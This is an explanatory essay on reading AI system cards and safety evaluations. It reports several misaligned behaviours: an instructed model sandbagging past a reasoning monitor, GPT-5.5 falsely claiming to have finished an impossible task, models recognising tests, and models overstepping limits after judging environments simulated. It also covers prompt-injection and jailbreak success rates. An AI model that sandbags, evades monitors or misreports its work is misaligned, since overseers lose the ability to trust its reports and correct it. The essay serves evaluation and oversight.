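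The same 31% is a maximum over checkpoints, which makes it a cautious figure for the previous claim. But it is weak evidence of how often the released Larch refuses a dangerous request, since it may come from a version that never refuses. To support a claim about refusals, the developer has to test the released version. If it has several results for that version, the cautious choice is the lowest refusal rate.

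OpenAI reported such a maximum for Astra in a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein. The ordinary model scored 0.40 and a version without the usual refusals scored 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. This result is a good reason to test both versions, since one might have expected the one without refusals to score higher.

OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers in some tests of biological knowledge. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%). Counting its refusals and partial answers as correct raised the score to 90%, above the expert baseline of 80%. This method suits a claim that a capability is low, because the claim should hold even if the model knew every answer it withheld. Astra's results didn't support such a claim, and OpenAI treats the model as highly capable in biology. But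 the 90% score assumes that Astra would have correctly answered the 16 questions it refused or only partly answered, and it might have got some or all of them wrong.

SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out, which helps explain why Astra has three scores on SecureBio's virology questions. OpenAI reports 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct, while SecureBio reports 57.8% for a pre-release version. None of these scores is a mistake, but if one model is reported at 63.11% and another at 57.8%, the difference may come from how refusals were counted.

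Developers also make many tests of everyday safety harder than real life. OpenAI, for example, takes its difficult test conversations from cases that its earlier models handled badly. The officer therefore shouldn't reject a model just because it fails 5% of such tests. But she also can't assume that the model will fail at most 5% of the time at her hospital, because patients may ask kinds of questions that the test doesn't include.

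### Getting the model to do its best

Taking the highest of several scores is cautious only if at least one attempt came close to what the model can do. Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a capability, including better prompts, more computing time, extra training and good tools. To show that a model lacks a capability, a developer needs an upper bound on what it can do, but OpenAI warns in both the GPT-5.5 and Astra cards that its capability results are lower bounds on what the models might achieve.

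The length of a test can determine its result. In one evaluation, OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, with up to 64 helper agents and no expert guidance. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Experts then found that this build lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

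The number of attempts also affects whether a test detects a capability. UK AISI tested whether GPT-5.5 could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a tester who tried only three times would have had a 73% chance of missing the capability. UK AISI also found that performance was still rising when the model reached the limits on how much text it could process, so larger limits would probably have produced higher scores.

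OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 was below its Critical level for cyber capability. A model at that level can produce working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search real, hardened software for flaws in campaigns that lasted several days and used a great deal of computing power. The model found promising leads but never produced a complete working attack. This is fairly strong evidence, much better than a low score on a quiz, although a single verified success with better tools would have overturned the conclusion.

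A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would sandbag on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably, which weakens any safety claim based on a low score.

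### Attackers who keep trying

An average failure rate describes requests drawn at random, but attackers choose their requests and try again when one fails. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it through instructions hidden in material it was reading, so 0.21% succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance could be higher if the attacker learns from failed attempts, or lower if the attacker keeps repeating a method that doesn't work.

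A claim about safeguards therefore has to include the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against 1,810 selected attacks of this kind and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a given scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ulurmak and Kurban also record which model was the target, what access the attacker had and who judged whether the attack worked. When these details are missing, they keep only a narrower claim, stated in words.

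Expert attackers sometimes refute a broad claim quickly. UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for testing GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

OpenAI also reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. Blocking known attacks is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop an attack nobody has tried yet. The officer could fairly conclude that a skilled team once broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards within a day and that OpenAI then strengthened them. The card contains no independent measurement of how long the same team would need now.

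### Models that recognise a test

All these results are easier to interpret if a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, but current models often notice that they are being tested. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of this in the written reasoning of 22.1% of GPT-5.5 samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo reported 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for Astra, so the increase doesn't just come from a change in the tests. Astra reached 50.6% at the maximum setting.

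Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and the model often recognised the tests. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models.

These figures count only what a model writes. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi, a blogger who reviews system cards, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Claude Opus 4.5. Further analysis suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. The rate may therefore fall even if a model recognizes tests just as often.

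Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how hard it is to reach a verdict from such measurements. According to the review *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, the model mentioned being tested more often than recent predecessors on one measure, but another measure suggested the opposite. Anthropic kept its assessment of the overall alignment risk at "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates test recognition. It adds that the models grading Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that Anthropic is more confident in some verdicts than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

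Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In UK AISI's hacking challenges, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the test exaggerates the danger. UK AISI was still investigating this, and noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

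OpenAI tried to check whether Astra did better than Sol on the coding tasks because it recognised that it was being tested. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. Recognition that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, but this method can't rule out recognition that they didn't write down. In the worst case, the model recognised every test, and 300 clean trials support "below 1%" only for requests that it takes to be tests.

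### Whether a system card is a safety case

The hospital still needs a way to use these results to make a decision. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation do this with a safety case, which *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) describes as a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A safety case needs a stated scope, a safety objective, evidence, and reasoning that connects the evidence to the objective.

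For the hospital, the objective might be that Larch Mini gives seriously harmful advice in at most one conversation in 100,000. To show this by testing the model alone, the hospital would need about 300,000 test conversations with no seriously harmful advice. If a nurse checks every reply and catches nine out of ten harmful ones, the model's own failure rate only has to be below one in 10,000, and 30,000 such conversations would be enough. But the hospital would then also need evidence that the nurses catch nine out of ten, and that they still do after reading good answers for six months. The Larch card might help show the model's failure rate, but it can't help show how many harmful replies the nurses catch.

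A safety case also has to describe the system as the hospital will use it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt gives it safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a written policy on when to ask users for approval, unauthorised transactions in a deliberately difficult test fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. A hospital that writes its own instructions should therefore test the model with them.

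Whether system cards already amount to safety cases depends partly on the definition of a safety case. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He observes that they are rarely labelled as safety cases, but that readers read them that way because each has to justify a release. In his view, the better ones let an outsider follow the reasoning from a measured capability through a threshold and safeguards to the remaining risk and the release decision.

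One of his examples is the card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but couldn't rule this out, so it released the model with the stronger protections. This part of the card comes close to a safety case, because a reader can see how the company reached its decision even if they disagree with the threshold or the tests.

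Most system cards leave out part of the safety argument. OpenAI describes its published account of Astra's safeguards as a summary of an internal report that informed its decision to release the model. The company sensibly withheld details that could help attackers, but outsiders can't check the reasoning that depends on those details. A system card is best treated as a source of evidence for a safety case, and sometimes as a summary of one. Even the full internal report would be about OpenAI's decision to release Astra to the public, so the hospital would still have to make its own case for using a model with patients.

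The kind of safety argument that developers need is also changing. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes arguments that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system would behave well even though it could do harm, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. In April 2026, OpenAI could still argue that GPT-5.5 was unable to carry out the most serious cyberattacks. By September, Astra had reached the Critical level, and the company was relying on safeguards and monitoring, with the model's own alignment as the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour. Evidence for alignment comes largely from tests of how a model chooses to behave, and these results are the hardest to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested.

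## When one model's results can stand for a related model

Suppose a developer reports in the Larch card that Larch refused all 300 dangerous requests in a test, but gives no such result for Larch Mini. The developer may still argue that Larch Mini would have passed too because it is closely related to Larch.

The argument needs one more premise, a limit on how far the two models can differ in the behaviour that the test measures. If f is a model's failure rate, and d is the most by which Larch Mini's rate could exceed Larch's, then

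f(Larch Mini) ≤ f(Larch) + d.

Larch had no failures in 300 trials, which puts its failure rate below about 1%. If Larch Mini's failure rate is at most half a percentage point higher than Larch's, it is below about 1.5%. Without any estimate of how much the two rates differ, the Larch trials set no upper limit on Larch Mini's failure rate.

Readers can't infer d from a shared family name, and d can be small for one behaviour and large for another. For example, gpt-5-thinking's results would have been a good proxy for the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini's safety on biology, but a bad one for its knowledge. The smaller model answered far fewer short factual questions correctly. But when OpenAI tested both models on difficult biology prompts from expert attackers, 92.1% of the larger model's replies were safe, compared with 93.6% of the smaller model's. On risky biology prompts that resembled real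 traffic, the figures were 95.7% and 96.8%.

### More computation on the same weights

OpenAI generally uses GPT-5.5's results as a proxy for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which adds parallel computation. But it tested Pro separately on a few dangerous capabilities, so readers can check directly whether the two models' results are similar on those.

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Comparison level |
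|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how for biological weapons | below 80% | below 80% | 81.67% | 80%, the expert baseline |
| Biochemistry problems | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | a rise of 30 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Picking the one protein in five that binds to a target | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA better than a standard free method does | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |

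On the biochemistry problems, the extra computation setting added 6.9 points, about five times the 1.35 points gained by moving to a new model, from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. On the test of practical know-how, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline and Pro scored just above it. If this test had the same 60 questions as the one in OpenAI's later Astra card, Pro got 49 right, one more than the baseline. A reader who used GPT-5.5 as a proxy for Pro would have wrongly concluded that Pro scored below the baseline.

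The error had no practical effect, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and had turned on the matching safeguards. The other two scores are so far below the comparison level that even a poor proxy would have led to the right conclusion.

All four tests measure what the models can do. GPT-5.5's results would also have to stand for how Pro behaves, and there is less published evidence for that. The card's tables on forbidden content, mental health and hijacking through hidden instructions include GPT-5.5 but not Pro. The two probably refuse at similar rates because they have identical weights. But if the Pro setting produces several answers and chooses one, the choice could filter out unsafe answers or favour unusually helpful ones, and outsiders can't tell which.

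OpenAI also skipped one set of hacking challenges for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated it, scoring too close to the top for the test to separate strong models. That was sensible, since Pro had no room to do better. For the same reason, similar scores on a saturated test are weak evidence that two models are alike. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation.

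In other tests, more computation makes a large difference. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave models six hacking tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. The weights were the same throughout, so anyone who judged the model by the limited result would have underestimated what an attacker who used more tokens could do with it.

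### Different safeguards around the same weights

Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos for customers it has vetted. In each section, Anthropic states which of the two it tested. It uses Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to measure what the public gets.

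Whether a result applies to a related model depends on which model has more safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts someone would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. That conclusion also holds for Fable 5.1, because its additional safeguards reduce the help a user can get. But Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable doesn't apply to Mythos, which lacks some of the filters such a jailbreak would have to get past.

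A proxy's results can err on the side of caution about danger but overstate usefulness. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but expects Fable's cyber filters to block some harmless work. A security team that chose Fable because of the Mythos result might find it less helpful than expected.

When Anthropic announced the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it also reported little misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and reasoned that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. This argument works well for behaviour that comes from the weights, such as lying about finished work.

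The case for applying one model's results to a related model is weaker when a safeguard changes which model answers. Anthropic later revised the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to describe a safeguard that hands requests about developing frontier language models to an Opus model. A Fable 5 user who triggers it gets answers from a model with different weights, and the tests on Mythos 5 don't cover those answers. In the same revision, Anthropic removed a footnote about alignment under an earlier version of the safeguard because the footnote no longer applied. The card for the 5.1 pair has a separate section on how such handovers affect behaviour.

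Products with the same weights can also differ in their instructions. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, as it had found with Opus 5.

### Further training

Further training changes a model's weights, even if its name stays the same. UK AISI has tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack that it also used to test GPT-5.5.

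In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. AISI concluded that its estimates of frontier AI capabilities can change meaningfully with later iterations of the same model.

The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts and the older one in three of ten, but ten attempts each are too few to establish that there was any difference. If the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as this would happen about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.37). The results are compatible with the newer checkpoint being anywhere from roughly 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better. If the true success rate had risen from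 30% to 60%, UK AISI would have needed about 42 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value for this difference is about 0.21, or about 0.07 for the two simulations combined. The newer checkpoint is therefore probably better, but the completion counts aren't conclusive.

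But a developer couldn't use the p-value of 0.37 to argue that the April results still apply either, because the test was too small to rule out a difference. UK AISI had good reason to stop at ten attempts, since each could use up to 100 million tokens, and there will often be similar reasons to keep the most informative tests small.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, while AISI later reported three completions in ten. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 58% of the time, so it could have arisen without any change to the model or the test.

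Other changes between related versions are large but limited to a narrow range of behaviour. Apollo Research, whose findings are in OpenAI's card, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. On Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions. Someone who used GPT-5.4's results to estimate GPT-5.5's would have been about right on most of these tests but wrong by a factor of four on the impossible task, and could not have known in advance which test would differ.

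A developer might instead claim that two models are alike because it trained them the same way. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 small, one-billion-parameter models. For each of 25 mixtures of pre-training text, they took three pre-training runs that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the text. They then gave two copies of each resulting model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

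Chang and colleagues sent the models 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 replies to each. For every pair of models, they calculated the correlation between failure rates on individual prompts. A correlation of 1 means that the prompts' relative success was the same on both models.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 |
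| Neither the text nor the run | 0.779 |

Two models from the same pre-training run failed on almost exactly the same prompts, but two models trained on the same text in separate runs were only slightly more alike than models trained on different text. Of 91 attack methods, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs when only the safety training had been repeated, and in 27% when the models came from separate pre-training runs.

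For the average failure rate, by contrast, the choice of text explained 49% of the differences between models, the pre-training run 32%, and the order of the safety training 19%. So tests of one model may give a fair estimate of how often a related model fails, but they may not predict well which attacks will succeed against it. A developer that blocks every jailbreak known to work on Larch may have done little to protect Larch Mini, which is a separate network.

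The two copies behind the 0.984 figure differed only in the order of the same training examples, so the figure doesn't show that further training is harmless. Chang and colleagues also cite work by Lu and others on copies of one model that differed only in the last 1% of their pre-training text. After identical later training, those copies refused differently. The largest models in the new experiment had a billion parameters, and nobody has repeated it at the size of a commercial flagship, where even one pre-training run is very expensive.

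SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and noted that they differed slightly from the final model. According to OpenAI, it planned to run the tests again on the released version and report any differences.

### Smaller and distilled siblings

The best evidence that safety carries over within a model family comes from Al Hasan and Biswas's *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (2026). They sent harmless and harmful prompts to 21 models with public weights, collected more than seven million replies, and used two of those models, one Llama and one Qwen, to label the replies. Llama models tended to refuse too much and Qwen models tended to refuse little, and both tendencies lasted over several generations. On a set of prompts about demographic groups, Llama's rate of harmful answers stayed below 0.12% from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B. Al Hasan and Biswas concluded that one version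 is a reasonable guide to others that share its later training.

The researchers acknowledged the limits of this result. The study had only a few generations per family, and the differences between the Llama and Qwen families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for needless refusals and 0.14 for harmful answers). Both families also had harmful-answer rates close to zero, which left little room for models in the same family to differ. A harder test might have revealed differences between them.

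In the same study, two related models behaved very differently. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to 29.71% of the harmful prompts in one test set, and Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.16%. The models have a common ancestor, because DeepSeek made its 7B model by training a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 to imitate answers from the much larger R1. Either model's result would have been a very poor proxy for the other's, despite their similar architecture.

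The benchmark study *aiXamine* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing sibling models that differed only in size, and distilled models with the models they came from. It attributes a model's safety mainly to how the developer aligned it rather than to size alone. But size still had an effect in the families it tested, apparently because a model needs to be large enough to learn complicated safety behaviour. Larch Mini could therefore have the same safety training as Larch and still fail to learn the subtler parts, such as recognising when a patient's polite question about doses is really about self-harm.

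Distillation can transfer some of a model's safety, depending on how the developer does it. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B, a model whose developers had built safety into its pre-training, to train SmolLM2-1.7B. The training supervised answers that the student had written itself instead of only showing it the teacher's. After further fine-tuning, which often weakens safety, attacks succeeded less often against this student than against students trained by other methods, on all four safety tests. The advantage was smaller but remained when the students were larger Llama models that split text into tokens differently. The officer therefore needs to know how the developer distilled Larch Mini from Larch, and whether anyone tested it against attacks afterwards.

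Testing a small model can also understate the risk from a larger one in the same family. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared models from the Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 families with and without their safeguards. Removing the safeguards increased effective dangerous capability more in larger models. The researchers warned that they had studied only two families, both with fairly light safeguards. They also estimated dangerous capability indirectly, by multiplying how often a model answered dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones.

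Developers sometimes report an average for the whole family instead of choosing a single proxy. Suppose the Larch family grows to five models and the developer sends 1,000 dangerous requests to each. Four models fail twice each (0.2%), and the fifth fails 42 times (4.2%). The average is (4 × 0.2% + 4.2%) / 5 = 1%, so the developer can truthfully write that Larch models fail 1% of the time, even though no individual model has that failure rate. A hospital that buys the fifth model gets a failure rate more than four times the reported average and 21 times that of the other four models. The developer already has the five separate rates, so publishing them would require no more testing.

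### Models that others have fine-tuned

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further and release the result. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The original model's card is therefore weak evidence about the safety of models trained from it, especially if their developers didn't repeat the safety training.

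The hospital might consider a model adapted for medicine. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports how often five models refused requests that would violate medical ethics. Refusal rates ranged from 10.2% for Meditron-7B, which was trained on medical text, to 74.9%. Another medical model, BioMistral-7B, refused 30.9%. The researchers attributed both low rates to a lack of instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

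The study didn't compare the two medical models with the general models they came from, so it doesn't show that medical training made them less safe. It does show that medical training can't replace safety training. A hospital that chose either model because a general chat model in the same family had good refusal scores would have been badly misled.

The hospital would face the same problem if it fine-tuned Larch Mini on its own letters to patients. The developer would never have seen the resulting model, and only the hospital could test it. If the hospital repeated the training later, it might need to test again, because Fraser and others found, as Chang and colleagues note, that changing only the random seed for fine-tuning can change how harmful a model is.

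### Lower numerical precision

Quantization seems a milder change because the provider doesn't train the model further and only rounds its weights, usually from 16 bits each to 8 or 4.

The effect of lower precision on safety depends on the model. In the clinical study, the choice of model mattered more than precision, but two of the five models became substantially less safe at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell by about a sixth, from 37.3% to 30.7%.

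Quantization can change refusal rates in either direction. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found that a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B complied with harmful requests more often than the original, while one 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often. That Llama version also more often refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes weakened refusals and sometimes strengthened them. A provider therefore can't assume that d is zero, or even that it knows whether quantization will make its model more or less likely to refuse.

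Total refusal rates can also hide much of the change in a model's behavior. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), researchers sent 320 harmful requests to each model before and after reducing the precision of its cache, a temporary store of what the model has already read and written in a conversation. They did not change the weights.

| Model, with a 4-bit cache | Refusals before | Refusals after | Share of earlier refusals that became answers |
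|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 5.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 38.4% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 20.2% |

Mixtral refused 120 requests before the change and 123 after it, a slight improvement. But while it newly refused 22 requests, it also answered 19 that it had previously refused. The better total should not reassure the hospital if those 19 include the request it worries about most.

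Gemma barely changed, so the original model was a very good proxy for the 4-bit version. But when the researchers reduced the cache to 2 bits, Gemma's refusal rate fell to 13.4%, and the original was no longer a good proxy.

A provider can't show that a compressed model is still safe just by showing that its answers are as good as before. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) tested six models from four families and found what it calls hidden danger, where a model's quality scores hold up while its safety gets worse. Most of the models tested had between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Compression may affect the safety of much larger models less, but a provider that relies on this should measure it.

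### When a proxy is reasonable

One model's results can reasonably stand for another's when the developer has identified every difference between the two models and has reason to think those differences matter little for the behaviour in question. If the developer says that the two models have the same weights but one uses more computation, a reader can see that refusals may carry over and that scores on hard problems may not. "Same family" is too vague to support that judgment, because it could refer to any of the differences above.

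The developer should also choose a proxy conservatively. To show that a dangerous ability is absent, it should test the strongest model with the most computation and the fewest safeguards. To show that refusals are reliable, it should test the variant least likely to refuse harmful requests. These may be different models. The largest model also isn't always the strongest, as OpenAI found when gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking at attacking simulated networks.

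The proxy's score should also be far enough from the threshold to leave room for error. GPT-5.5 scored 13.82% on DNA design, against a threshold of 80%, so Pro could have scored several times higher without crossing it. If a proxy passes by only one or two points, the limit on d must be much tighter, and the related model usually needs a separate test.

The most direct way to find that limit is to give both models the same prompts and compare their replies one by one. The developer should decide beforehand how large a difference it would accept, then show that the real difference is smaller. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* recommends a procedure called two one-sided tests for readers who need a firm claim that a compressed model is as safe as the original. One test checks that the compressed model isn't worse than the original by more than the accepted amount, and the other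 checks that it isn't better by more than that amount. For safety, usually only the first test matters. Unlike a p-value of 0.37, passing both tests is positive evidence that the two models are alike.

Developers may reasonably object that testing every variant like this is wasteful when the tests take a lot of work. Outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5, and repeating all of that work for a model with identical weights and a slightly different time limit would make little sense.

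Many tests of refusals are much cheaper. Suppose Larch Mini's true failure rate is 0.6% and the hospital wants evidence that it is below 1%. It uses a one-sided test with a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model that fails exactly 1% of the time, and it wants an 80% chance of passing Larch Mini. The usual formula gives

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.006 × 0.994)) / (0.01 − 0.006)]² ≈ 3,300 prompts.

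Larch Mini would pass if it failed no more than 23 times. A test with 300 prompts would be much less useful, because the hospital could conclude that the failure rate was below 1% only if there were no failures. A model that fails 0.6% of the time would have no failures in only about 16% of such tests.

If each prompt is 300 tokens, the 3,300 prompts come to about a million tokens, which would cost about $10 to send to the most expensive model on OpenAI's list. Generating and grading the replies would cost more, and someone has to write good prompts, but the developer can reuse the prompts for every variant.

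The number of prompts needed rises steeply as a model's true rate approaches the limit. If Larch Mini's true rate were 0.9%, the same test would need about 59,000 prompts. The developer might then do better to improve the model than to prove that it only just passes.

A quick comparison of two models also can't replace every longer test. If Larch and Larch Mini give matching replies to 3,300 dangerous requests, that is good evidence that they refuse such requests in similar ways, but very little evidence of whether both could carry out a 32-step attack on a company network. For abilities like that, the developer can run the full test on the variant it expects to be strongest, run a shorter version on the others, and then run the full test on any that do surprisingly well.

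## Whether the tested model is the one that users reach

Suppose the developer tests Larch Mini itself, on the snapshot `larch-mini-2026-03-10`, and the model passes every test. The hospital's software will send patients' questions to an address that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the answers will come back labelled "Larch Mini". The purchasing officer can't inspect the weights behind that address, so she has only the supplier's word that the answers come from the model described in the card.

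Users could reach a different model from the one tested even if nobody has committed fraud. The model's name may now point to a newer snapshot, a cloud company may be running the weights at lower precision, or an engineer may have changed a filter. Researchers know much more about whether outsiders could check for such changes than about how often they happen.

### What developers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall looked for a chain of custody at nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They scored each developer on 29 questions, such as whether customers can request a version that won't silently change, whether the changelog covers changes that affect safety, and how much notice customers get before the developer retires a model. They asked four other questions about seven hosts, companies such as Amazon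 and Together AI that run models on their own servers and sell access to them.

One author did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and collected more than 270 pieces of evidence. The other author then checked whether the evidence justified each score, but did not rescore the developers. When all nine developers got zero on a question, the authors searched for counterexamples. A second scorer might still have judged borderline cases differently, and the study didn't measure how often two scorers would disagree.

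Developers could earn up to 37 points, because some questions were worth more than one. The average was 16.4, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta, whose API was open only to a limited group for part of the study, to 23 for OpenAI. For companies without a comparable chatbot, Abraham and Bucknall left out the two questions that compare a developer's chatbot with its API. Cohere's 22 points were therefore out of 35, which gave it a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI (62.9% against 62.2%).

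The answers to individual questions are more useful to the hospital than the totals, which don't help much because many of the points are for things like retirement notices. Cohere had the highest percentage score even though its safety report doesn't identify the snapshot it tested.

| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results given as numbers | 7 of 9 |
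| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Instructions for requesting one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety document that identifies the tested snapshot | 1 of 9, partially |
| A way to check that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |
| The dated snapshot behind the developer's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

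Most of these developers had already run the tests and published the results. Including the tested snapshot's identifier with the results would take almost no extra work, though it wouldn't prove that the developer serves that snapshot to users.

Anthropic is the partial exception. It states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the model's identifier refers to a fixed snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so not every score comes from the released model. Customers also have to trust that the weights, instructions and filters behind the identifier are the ones Anthropic tested.

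Abraham and Bucknall consulted many of these documents in May 2026, so some developers may have improved theirs since.

### The GPT-5 card and the API

Even when a model is well documented, its developer may not specify which version it tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers a snapshot called `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor who wants to repeat one of its safety tests can't tell from the card which snapshot to use.

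The identifier `gpt-5-2025-08-07` probably refers to gpt-5-thinking, or something very close to it, because OpenAI published the card on August 7, 2025, and wrote in it that the API gives direct access to the thinking model. But OpenAI ran some of the card's tests on earlier or "near-final" versions. If the auditor's score differs from the card's by four points, she can't tell whether OpenAI made a mistake, she tested a different version, or she set up the test differently.

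She would find it even harder to check gpt-5-main, because the card doesn't list it among the models available through the API. People reach it through ChatGPT's router, which OpenAI continuously trains on signals such as when users switch models and which replies they prefer. A patient's question about chest pain might therefore go to gpt-5-thinking one month and gpt-5-main the next, even if neither model has changed.

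Safety can depend on which model answers. On one set of jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking produced unsafe output 0.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 6.6%, so a change in the router could make ChatGPT noticeably more or less safe.

The scores also depend on OpenAI's policies, because its automated graders check whether each reply breaks them. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service and aren't tied to a model version. If OpenAI changes the rules the graders apply, the same replies could get a different score.

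### Names that move to newer models

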